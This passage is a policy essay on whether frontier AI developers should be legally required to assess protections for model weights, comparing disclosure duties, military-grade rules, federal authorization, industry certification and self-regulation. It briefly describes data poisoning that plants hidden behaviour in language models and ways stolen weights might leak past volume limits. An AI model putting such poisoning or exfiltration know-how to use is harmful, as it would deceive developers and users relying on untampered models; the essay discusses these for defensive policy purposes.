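*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a lighter starting point. Companies would have to tell the government what physical and cyber protections they use to prevent weight theft and to keep attackers from interfering with training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 created a reporting duty of this kind, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

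A duty to inform mainly requires companies to report their security measures. A company could describe these accurately without studying whether an attacker could defeat them, so the government would need to ask about tests and known weaknesses to get something close to an assessment. Even a plain description could be useful, because Belfield expects frontier regulation to cover only about five to 10 very large companies, few enough for a small team of officials to compare their answers and notice which one was falling behind. The drawback is that the government's records on these companies would also be worth stealing.

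Belfield sees this as the first step towards stricter rules. As models become more dangerous, the government could turn the descriptions into fixed requirements based on RAND's levels, and intelligence agencies could help companies reach SL4 and SL5. He also suggests that companies might have to submit a risk assessment before each frontier training run, including details of their information security. He argues that the extra burden would be small because companies already plan these runs carefully. Governments could deny uncooperative companies the advanced chips they need for training.

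In spring 2026, the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies asking for similar information. *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施*, a report in Taiwan's *Liberty Times* (盧, 2026), lists their questions. The senators asked whether each company was confident that it could stop thieves backed by the Chinese state from taking its weights and, if not, what new technology or policies it would need. They also asked how each company screened its staff and whether it had a way to report a theft to the government.

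Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent his own letters to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to model weights, and for information about the companies' defences. He warned that theft by China could erase the American lead in AI with a single click, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

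Khanna's warning is about what could happen, and Alper notes that few thefts of weights are publicly known. But Khanna's letters show how little Congress can find out under the present rules. Companies do not have to answer such letters, and those that do can each describe their security in their own way. A duty like Belfield's would require answers and could make them comparable.

### Military-grade security

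Some former officials and academics want requirements that go well beyond disclosure. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the *Financial Times* in 2026 that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her view carries some weight because she has seen how a major state attacks protected systems. But she doesn't specify in that remark whether the law should require companies to assess their security, disclose it or meet a particular standard.

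In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that the United States treats frontier developers as ordinary technology companies when they are closer to private nuclear facilities. He criticizes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to make developers disclose their safety evaluations and plans, arguing that disclosure cannot stop Chinese spies. The same objection applies to the state laws passed since he wrote, which rely mainly on published frameworks.

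Arnold would divide models into three groups by risk. Low-risk models would face almost no rules. Developers of intermediate models would have to disclose their safety work and undergo evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy around the models' weights and the most sensitive methods. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centres, vet and clear the staff, and classify the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

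Arnold's evidence comes largely from an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000 and a way to reconstruct a small model's design from its hardware's power consumption. These examples suggest that developers have weaknesses an ordinary software audit would miss, but they do not show how often such attacks would succeed against a particular frontier developer. Arnold's claim that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to model weights is also an inference rather than a report of a documented theft.

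His argument is stronger because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. A government that waited for proof of a dangerous capability before requiring strong protection would get that protection years late. An early assessment would at least show which repairs would take longest while there was still time to start them.

Military-grade rules would have drawbacks besides their financial cost. American security clearances generally require citizenship, so developers might have to keep some of their foreign researchers away from their most important work. Classification would also make it harder for outside scientists to check a company's safety claims.

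Arnold suggests that the government share the cost by investing in security alongside developers. The externality argument supports this. In the worked example, people outside the company receive about $61 million of the $68 million benefit, so it would be reasonable for taxpayers to contribute to the extra $21.6 million. An externality is a reason for government action, but a subsidy can sometimes correct it as well as a mandate can. A subsidy would still require some assessment, since officials would have to know which weaknesses they were paying to fix.

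### Whether computing power is a good measure of risk

SAFE-AI and Belfield's plan both use training computation to decide which developers have duties. Arnold would look at capabilities instead, including autonomous decision-making, strategic planning and possible military uses. This is appealing because computation measures the effort that went into a model rather than what the model can do.

The difference grows as training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers need half as much computation each year to reach the same capability. After two years, they could use 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match a model that once took 10^26. SAFE-AI would place the new model in Tier 2, where the table requires no government penetration tests, although the model would be just as dangerous if stolen.

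Belfield's main argument for basing rules on computation is that governments can apply them before training starts. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then a thief may already have the weights. But they know roughly how much computation they will use before they start, because they must secure the chips and electricity. A rule based on computation can therefore require an assessment before the weights exist.

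Computation is also easier to verify than capability. The use of chips and electricity leaves records, while the result of a capability test depends on who runs it and how hard they try. If duties depended on capability alone, a developer could reduce its obligations by testing its own model half-heartedly, which would bring back the problem of self-grading. Regulators can also use computation to estimate how much a thief would save on training by stealing a model instead of building one, which they could not do from a capability test.

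A threshold also exempts most companies from the duty. Belfield expects only a few developers to be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. He acknowledges that his case depends on capable models continuing to need huge, visible concentrations of chips. Better algorithms could weaken that case, as could techniques for spreading a training run across many smaller sites.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on computation alone, but it does not defeat the case for a legal duty. Lawmakers could use computation to decide which developers must assess their security before training begins, then capability tests to decide how much protection the finished model needs. SAFE-AI's board could already adjust its thresholds as training became more efficient. Congress could also let the board move a model into a higher tier, so that a small but dangerous model would receive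 the same protection as a large one.

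## The case for voluntary and conditional assessment

Opponents of a legal duty can still support security assessments. A company may study how someone could steal or sabotage its weights because it wants to protect its property, or because a customer or industry body requires it. Supporters of these arrangements argue that developers already have good reasons to guard their weights, that legal rules go out of date quickly, and that strict security slows research and burdens small companies most. A government file of every developer's weaknesses would also attract spies.

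The Trump administration has leaned this way. According to Mitch and colleagues, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 played down regulation and proposed that the government and developers share more information about threats. The plan also said that "promoting resilient and secure AI development and deployment should be a core activity" of the government. Anthropic had asked for "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies" in a March 2025 letter about the forthcoming plan.

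Some outside writers have recommended similar policies. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article published in The Cipher Brief before the plan, warned that "private AI companies cannot adequately address the threats alone". It still asked for voluntary guidelines, citing the government's safety manual for biological laboratories as a precedent. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend voluntary frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards.

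None of this is an outright argument against a statute. Someone who recommends voluntary guidelines may think they are the best policy or only the easiest to get adopted, and a company can want both government help and a law. Mitch and colleagues set out the objections to a mandate in more detail but do not endorse them.

### Developers' own reasons to guard weights

RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organization's work and says companies have always had a commercial motive to secure them. A developer also has a reputation to protect, since business customers who trust it with their data may leave after a serious breach.

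The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on basic security describes what a conscientious company might do if no law required it. The forum, an industry non-profit, recommends that developers review their security before they first deploy a system, after significant changes, and periodically. It also recommends simulated attacks, searches for signs that an intruder has got in, and independent audits "even when not required". Its advice on backups addresses a gap in the security measures of the EU's Code of Practice. A company that did all this would complete most of a security assessment. But the forum says its recommendations "may not apply to all firms in all situations", so each company can decide which to follow.

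The commercial motive weakens the case for a duty to assess more than it weakens the case for a duty to reach a set level of security. The developer in the earlier worked example spent less on security than the public interest required, but it still wanted an accurate assessment because it needed one to decide how much to spend. It had no similar reason to share the results.

Developers' motive to protect their models also depends on the kind of attack. Banerjee and Aarne think the market deals well with threats to availability, since an outage immediately loses a company revenue and customers. They are more worried about secret alteration. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. These models were small by frontier standards, but the experiment suggests that an attacker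 may not need to poison much of the training data. The developer and its customers might not notice the hidden behaviour, which makes it hard for customers to reward good protection.

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will fund the necessary research and engineering. Their preference for voluntary frameworks still makes sense, because they find that nobody has defined security levels for this kind of attack, so a law passed now would have no standard to hold companies to.

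Companies also disagree about how dangerous their models are. Mitch and colleagues note that in 2023 Meta's chief AI scientist called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous". A company that took this view might protect its weights as valuable property without preparing for thieves who wanted to hurt people. Even companies that take the danger seriously follow different standards. The published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on at least six sets of standards and guidance, which would make them hard for an outsider to compare.

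### Speed, cost and competition

Regulators usually have to draft a rule, consult the public and answer objections before companies must follow it, and attackers can change their methods in the meantime. Mitch and colleagues worry that even NIST's voluntary standards may take too long, because the agency seeks broad agreement. NIST has started a "Zero Drafts" project to produce draft standards faster, but a hasty standard could commit companies to measures before anyone knows whether they work. RAND published its list of controls for SL3 nearly 27 months after it first described the level, even though it did not have to turn the list into law.

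The fact that attacks change is a good argument against writing detailed security measures into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring assessments, because the basic steps of an assessment stay the same. If a law required an assessment every year, each one could cover the latest attacks without any change to the law.

Strict security can also slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main principle for protecting research methods is compartmentalization, where staff see only what they need for their own work. A researcher who cannot see another team's results may repeat its failed experiments. However, RAND found that most uses of weights do not require staff to read the full file, so weights should be easier to restrict than ideas.

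The size of the American lead partly determines how much a law would help unregulated Chinese rivals. The Cipher Brief article cited estimates in 2025 that Chinese AI was seven to 10 months behind. On those figures, a three-month delay for security would use up 30 to 43 percent of that lead. That is a reason to avoid unnecessary delays, though a theft could shrink the lead more than a delay would.

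The same competition could also undermine a voluntary scheme. Mitch and colleagues expect that fear of foreign rivals would discourage some developers from joining an industry certification programme. If good security does make companies lose their lead, they have a reason to avoid it whether or not the law requires it.

Fixed costs are a separate problem. Suppose an assessment and the resulting repairs cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $40 billion in annual sales, 4 percent for one with $500 million and 40 percent for one with $50 million. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, already describe federal security rules for contractors as a significant barrier. These firms often have no security team and must keep paying for upgrades, training and new assessments.

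A threshold could exempt most small companies. If a start-up spends $300 million training a frontier model, the extra $20 million would add about 7 percent to that cost. This could hurt a company with little revenue, but it might be reasonable if the model would be dangerous in a thief's hands.

RAND's point that companies cannot responsibly share all their security information partly supports the worry about a central file. If eight developers all send their lists of weaknesses to one agency, a spy may be able to get them all with a single break-in instead of breaking into eight companies.

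This is an objection to a duty to report, since a company can assess its security without sending the results anywhere. It also applies to some voluntary schemes, because a certification body would collect security documents from its members. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the detailed findings at the company's offices and taking away only a short summary. RAND still wants policymakers to be able to discuss security risks with developers, and warns that one security team's unusual view of those risks could affect people far beyond the company.

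### Authorization for federal use

Mitch and colleagues describe three alternatives to their SAFE-AI statute. One, SecureAI Authorization, would make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. It would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. The White House budget office would issue the policy, and federal purchasing rules would require authorization for the AI systems that agencies buy. It could be adopted faster than SAFE-AI because Congress would not need to pass a new law.

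The programme office would choose a security level based on how agencies planned to use the model and how sensitive their data was. The developer would then hire an accredited outside assessor to test its security, and submit a plan explaining how it met the required controls. If the office approved the plan, agencies could use the model for a fixed period, such as two years. During that time, the developer would have to scan for weaknesses, report incidents, undergo periodic audits and repeat the assessment after major changes to the model.

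Companies would join to win federal business. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A developer that fell short would first have to write a plan to correct the problem. If it did not carry out the plan, the office could bar it from new federal work, withdraw its authorization entirely or warn other agencies that use its models.

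These penalties would matter less to a company that sells mainly to businesses and consumers. Even if a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue had received all $4.3 billion in one year, that money would have been about 11 percent of its revenue. Federal spending may have grown since then, but the largest developers could probably still afford to refuse. Agencies that depended on a model might also be reluctant to stop using it.

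Another problem is that the sample scheme sets security levels by what the government does with a model rather than by what a thief could do with it. A model that handles personnel or financial records needs protection between SL1 and SL3, one that handles law-enforcement data needs SL4, and one that handles Secret or Top Secret material needs SL5. A model that could help someone build a weapon might therefore need only basic protection if agencies used it for personnel work. The government might also find no supplier for its most sensitive work, since RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

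SecureAI would nevertheless close a gap. Agencies can already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, but developers do not have to apply all the same controls to the systems where they build those models. A saboteur could alter a model there before it reached the approved cloud. SecureAI would extend the requirements to developers, with particular attention to secret changes made during development.

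### Certification by an industry body

Another alternative is for developers to create and run their own certification body, which Mitch and colleagues call the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). A committee of developers and security experts would write the requirements, and government representatives could attend but not vote. The Frontier Model Forum or the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, might be a starting point.

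A developer that joined would register its models, submit a self-assessment and undergo an audit by an outside assessor accredited by FASSO. A committee would decide whether to certify the developer and record the result in a public register. A separate panel would hear disputes between developers and auditors. Certified developers would have to report security incidents and undergo further assessments.

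Companies would have weaker reasons to join than under SecureAI. Members could influence the standards and use the certificate to reassure customers, while companies that stayed out might look careless. A member that failed an audit would get time to fix the problem. If it did not, FASSO could suspend or withdraw its certificate and publish a summary of its violations. FASSO would have no power to fine a company that had never joined or to shut down its training runs.

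The threat of publicity could also keep companies from joining, since a developer with weak security might prefer having no certificate to losing one in public. FASSO could make its standards easier to meet, but then customers would learn less from the certificate. Mitch and colleagues also observe that industry-run schemes in other sectors have relied on government-backed enforcement powers, which no AI industry body has.

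FASSO's main advantage is its members' expertise. Developers know which controls would stop real work and which would cause little trouble, and they could revise the standards as their systems changed. Mitch and colleagues point out that the most difficult measure is not always the most effective, so an industry body might get more protection for the same money. They also think companies may more willingly follow rules they helped write. But developers would help set the standard and choose the auditors, which would bring back part of the conflict of interest in self-grading. Officials, customers or insurers could counter this by asking to see the audit report as well as the certificate.

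### Self-regulation with government help

Under the lightest option, each developer would choose its own security measures, and the government would offer help that only it can provide. Mitch and colleagues suggest threat intelligence, staff vetting and penetration tests, along with better technical standards. Companies would take part because the help was useful, and those that refused it or ignored the advice would face no formal penalty.

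Intelligence agencies and AI companies could share threat intelligence with each other. In one example, an intelligence agency learns that hackers are sending deceptive emails to AI companies. It writes a warning that does not reveal its secret sources, and a lead agency passes this to the companies' security teams. The teams search their networks and report the results, even if they find nothing. The lead agency combines the reports, removes the companies' names and sends the results to the intelligence agencies. The lead agency then sends more details to any company that found signs of the attack.

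This would be more helpful than much of what the government shares today. People whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed complained that official warnings were sometimes irrelevant and came from too many agencies. One wanted less technical data and more analysis to help executives decide how much to spend on security. The government may be the only source that can tell a company that a foreign intelligence service has made its weights a priority, which could change which attackers the company considers in an assessment.

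Government penetration tests could also be more thorough than commercial ones. Mitch and colleagues describe an eight-month exercise that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran against a civilian federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two to three months. Some government teams use classified intelligence to imitate Chinese or Russian hackers. Banerjee and Aarne propose adding a sabotage test in which intelligence agencies attack the developer's infrastructure while private specialists try to poison its models.

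Developers might not want government hackers in their networks. They could fear losing trade secrets, or expect officials who found a weakness to demand more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's defenders watch and respond to the attack as it happens. A shortage of testers may be harder to solve. Government teams already struggle to meet demand, and the agency that ran the eight-month exercise lost some of its testers in early 2025.

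The government could help vet staff by giving security clearances to people in sensitive jobs, running a more limited background check, or comparing names with its databases and telling the company only whether each person passed. A limited check might include foreign researchers, who generally cannot get clearances, but it would need new legal authority. None of these methods would reliably catch an employee who was careless or who sold access. They could also delay hiring, intrude on employees' privacy and flag innocent people because of old or incomplete records.

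### How the four options compare

Mitch and colleagues rate SAFE-AI and its three alternatives as follows. In the last column, "high" means the option keeps the burden on companies low.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps industry burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (SAFE-AI) | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use (SecureAI) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
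| Industry certification (FASSO) | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Nobody has tried any of the three formal schemes on frontier developers, so these ratings are judgments. The comparison does not estimate costs or how many thefts each option would prevent. The ratings also assume that each scheme works roughly as designed. SAFE-AI could do worse if Congress underfunded it, and SecureAI could do better if federal contracts became essential to developers.

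Every option has the same rating for security as for compliance, so the second column adds little to the first. The table mostly shows one trade-off, in which stronger enforcement improves security but increases the burden. Certification appears to offer better security than self-regulation with no more burden, which would leave little reason to choose self-regulation. But elsewhere in the report, Mitch and colleagues describe the burden of certification as moderate. That seems more plausible, since members would have to pay for audits and repairs that self-regulation would not require.

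Governments could also combine the options. Developers could receive threat intelligence and penetration tests under SAFE-AI, and federal buyers could accept an industry certificate as evidence of good security. Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is and whether market incentives are strong enough. A government that expects moderate rather than catastrophic harm has less reason to accept SAFE-AI's costs and may prefer a lighter scheme.

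### Is there a settled standard?

Opponents of a mandate can also argue that there is no agreed standard for securing weights. RAND advised against treating its 2024 security levels as compliance requirements, which is what a legislature would do if it copied them into law. RAND has since called its similar framework for research secrets "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from SL2, SL3 and SL4 with five existing sets of security standards and guidance. They found no explicit standard for several measures, including monitoring how people and programs use the weights, staging attempts to steal them, and vetting investors who could gain influence over the company. Two auditors who saw the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether a developer had done enough.

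The lack of a national standard matters most if developers must reach a set level of security. Without one, a developer can still hire testers to try to copy its weights, and it will learn something if they succeed. It can also use existing assessment guidance. In *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) offer organizations practical steps for reducing the most relevant risks to an AI system, though they do not intend the guide to replace compliance frameworks. But without a common standard, a regulator would struggle to compare two companies' assessments or decide which company had to improve.

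The 262 controls for SL3 that RAND published in August 2026 partly answer this objection. A control is a single safeguard, such as closing an employee's account on the day they leave. The set is based on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that federal agencies use to protect their own systems, including through access to systems, activity logs, staff screening and physical security. Many auditors already know the catalogue, so they would not have to learn an entirely new system.

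The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed them so that developers could introduce them in stages. A company could use them for its own assessment, a federal buyer could include them in a contract, and an industry body could base a certificate on them.

RAND's estimate of six to 12 months may be too short for companies with older or more complicated systems. A high score could also mislead, because a developer with 261 of the 262 controls in place might still leave its weights exposed if the missing control was an important one. Controls on access to the weight file also might not stop someone from poisoning the training data.

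The SL3 set does not settle what developers should do about major states. Mitch and colleagues want government and industry to test some of the hardware protections that the higher levels rely on before anyone writes standards for those protections. One example is confidential computing, which keeps data isolated while a chip is using it. Some AI chips support it, but as of 2025 nobody had used it at the scale needed to train and run frontier models.

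*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an early proposal for SL5, lists 43 controls intended to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan these years ahead. A company that adopted it now could start on a secure data centre but would still have to work out much of its software security itself.

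## The case that guarding weights achieves little

Supporters and opponents of a legal duty mostly agree that weights are worth protecting, but disagree about who should decide how. Sceptics argue that protecting them achieves little, because a determined state will steal the weights whatever the developer does, and rivals can get similar capabilities without stealing anything. Some add that strict rules on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, may push users towards models with less oversight. If the sceptics are right, a security assessment would mostly describe a danger that nobody can reduce or that hardly matters.

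### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes "security doomers", who think developers cannot protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees with them but finds their view reasonable. An attacker has many possible ways in and needs only one to work. Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had gone to great lengths to protect. That attack, Stuxnet, reportedly cost about $1 billion, the same as the budget RAND assumes for its most capable class of attacker.

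Brundage also accepts that competition limits what developers can do. Writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could adopt a measure that halved its pace of research without falling behind. He expected companies to improve their security too slowly to stop the most capable states from stealing the very powerful systems he thought would soon exist.

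Brundage's answer is to concentrate on protecting the weights. A model with a trillion parameters fills a few terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to the file. Even most of the developer's own researchers can work without it. The weights could stay inside a data centre whose cables carried only approved kinds of data, in limited amounts, while people used the model from outside. Several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights, and well-funded testers would repeatedly try to steal them. Brundage compares weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic. Billions of people depend on these keys, and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

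The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a key is tiny and can stay inside one sealed device, while a popular model runs on many chips that constantly send out responses. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send out roughly four terabytes of text a day, twice the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. A limit on volume alone might therefore not stop a patient thief, so the system would also have to check what kind of data was leaving. Brundage's design includes such checks, but it relies partly on confidential computing, which he considered unready for full-size models.

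He aims to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it, though he does not expect perfect security. Making theft harder can deter even a state, because its best hackers have other work to do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 of their standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A developer at SL4 should be able to stop most of the standard operations. The state would then have to decide whether to use one of its few top-priority operations on the model or on, say, a military target.

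However, the cost of recreating a model may be the wrong benchmark for a state that cannot buy enough advanced chips. Such a state may be unable to train a comparable model at any price, so it could reasonably spend far more on stealing one than the developer spent on training it.

Delaying a theft is also valuable. Suppose a new model is six months ahead of anything else the thief could get. Stealing it on the day it is finished would gain the thief six months, but only two if breaking in took four months. The developer would have to keep protecting each new model, but not every old one forever.

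The sceptics' argument is therefore good against a law that demands SL5 immediately, but weaker against a duty to assess, since a developer that cannot stop a major state still needs to know whether it can stop a criminal gang. Brundage's reply does not establish that assessment should be compulsory, though. He mainly wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for better security technology, including shared software that lets staff use weights without being able to copy them.

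### Models that anyone can download

A thief has less reason to steal a model if a free one is nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is generous to open models, because they had to come out ahead in at least 5 percent of statistical resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

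In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar lag in hacking ability. The leading open models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from that February. It did worse in a simulated attack on a company network, where it only matched a closed model from November 2025. That attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

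AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and its results apply only to hacking. AISI also cautions that these results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in ability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Open models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A criminal who can do this with a free model may not need to steal a better one. The same page puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so the lag remains near the top of AISI's range.

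Other evidence suggests that the general lag is longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers may train their models on public test questions or tune them to do well on those tests. But researchers often run private tests through outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly and make them look worse than they are.

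These estimates measure how old a closed model is by the time an open one matches it, so they don't show how long today's best model will keep its lead. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles, with one developer making a breakthrough and pulling ahead before others work out how it was done and catch up. If so, an average lag understates what a thief could gain just after a breakthrough.

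The estimate may understate the gain from theft even more for models that developers withhold. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and its estimate covers only models with enough public test results. A single model can also be far ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead on hacking. If open models stayed four to seven months behind the trend, they would take roughly 11 to 14 months to match it. This range is rough because it combines estimates from different tests, but a thief could gain much more than four months.

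A short lag therefore makes preventing theft less valuable, but not worthless. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A theft could remove that time. Lawmakers could also relax the duty once an open model has caught up, much as the EU's Code of Practice does.

Free models also do nothing to prevent sabotage. A hospital that relies on a secretly altered model is in danger even if an equally good one is available to download, because it does not know to switch. A developer that loses a training run to an attack still has to pay for another. Even if the lag fell to zero, there would still be a reason to assess the risk of sabotage.

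### Training on a rival's answers

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This method, called distillation, does not require access to the weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with only about 4 billion.

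Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, but doubts that this can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than 10 times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distilled copies also get worse as they get smaller. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition test, while distilled copies with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6 and 28.9 percent.

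The evidence is patchy, and distillation may work much better for a narrow skill than for general ability. Someone who wants a model for hacking networks may not need the copy to be good at anything else.

Distillation is nevertheless a poor substitute for theft when the developer withholds the model, because rivals cannot collect its answers to train on. A developer can also sell its best model only to selected customers. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger for a widely available chatbot than for an unreleased model with dangerous abilities. An assessment of a widely available model should still cover distillation, such as whether the company would notice a customer collecting billions of tokens.

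### Ideas that leave in people's heads

Rivals can also train better models if they learn how a developer built its own. This knowledge is harder to contain than weights because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Experts at their workshop said that some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The attention mechanism behind modern language models, for example, is an idea small enough to leak this way.

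The study lists 44 ways to steal research ideas, six of them specific to ideas rather than weights. They include coaxing secrets out of staff, learning them from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Experts thought even amateurs could use several of the 44.

New ideas also make a stolen model less valuable by making a replacement cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a training run that cost $200 million would cost about $25 million two years later. Outsiders can sometimes come close to rebuilding a model without a leak. Epoch AI describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public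 information.

Brundage concedes that protecting most research secrets would cost too much. But stolen ideas, unlike stolen weights, can't be used immediately. Epoch AI notes that even a company that learned a rival's methods instantly might need another three months to train a model with them, while the rival kept improving. A criminal group with few chips or engineers would still have good reason to prefer the weights.

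A law that covered only weights would therefore leave out valuable research ideas, but the omission may be sensible. Protecting ideas at the equivalent of SL4 involves strict rules on employees' international travel, a duty to report relationships, and reviews of what employees publish. Developers can restrict access to weights without controlling so much of their employees' lives. Assessors could still record which research secrets would make stolen weights more useful, even if the law didn't require developers to protect all those secrets.

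### Users who move to less supervised models

The remaining objection is that restrictions may move risks elsewhere. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that limiting access to open models without offering a supervised alternative drives people to foreign providers, unauthorized tools and illegal supply chains. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips despite American export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

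Gomes writes about limits on open models rather than security rules for closed ones, and his evidence does not show that protecting weights drives users away. Users would leave only if security made closed models noticeably more expensive, slower to be released or harder to use.

Price already drives many users to open models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), a software executive attributes their rapid growth to flagship models being "too expensive", and another says that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. In the earlier example, an assessment and repairs cost the largest developer only 0.05 percent of its revenue, so few customers would notice if it passed on the whole cost. Measures that delayed new models by months could have a larger effect, so this objection is stronger against a very high security standard than against a duty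 to assess.

A security rule can encourage openness more directly if it applies only to closed models, because a developer can escape it by publishing the weights. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by requiring an assessment before and during training, whether or not the developer plans to publish. Theft would matter less for a model that was about to become public, but sabotage during training could affect everyone who downloaded it.

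MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes a related case for treating open and closed models alike. He notes that the federal government's voluntary review apparently excludes open models, and argues that publishing weights should not excuse a developer from testing for dangerous behaviour. His proposal concerns what models do rather than how developers guard them, but it would make publishing weights a less attractive way to avoid regulation.

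Critics reply that governments cannot enforce a ban on a dangerous open model once people have downloaded it. MacCarthy answers that most users rely on hosting platforms and cloud companies that American law can reach, and that cooperation with China could help with the rest. Such enforcement might keep a banned model out of ordinary businesses, but it would not recover copies already on private machines. An assessment before release is more useful because the developer can still repair a tampered model or decide not to publish it.

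## How well developers protect weights today

The argument for leaving security to developers depends on how well they manage it without a law. The leading American companies have put more effort into protecting their weights since 2024, when RAND found that none of its priority measures were widely used. They have restricted staff access and hired people from intelligence agencies, and Anthropic has published an account of its own weaknesses. But Anthropic says its defences would not stop a capable state.

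### What Anthropic promises

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy on catastrophic risks. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It is voluntary and includes a log of changes, so readers can see which promises have become stronger or weaker.

Anthropic's policy began as what its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. More capable models would need stricter protections. Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). This is the company's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3.

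In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do. The table compares the two on theft and sabotage.

| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
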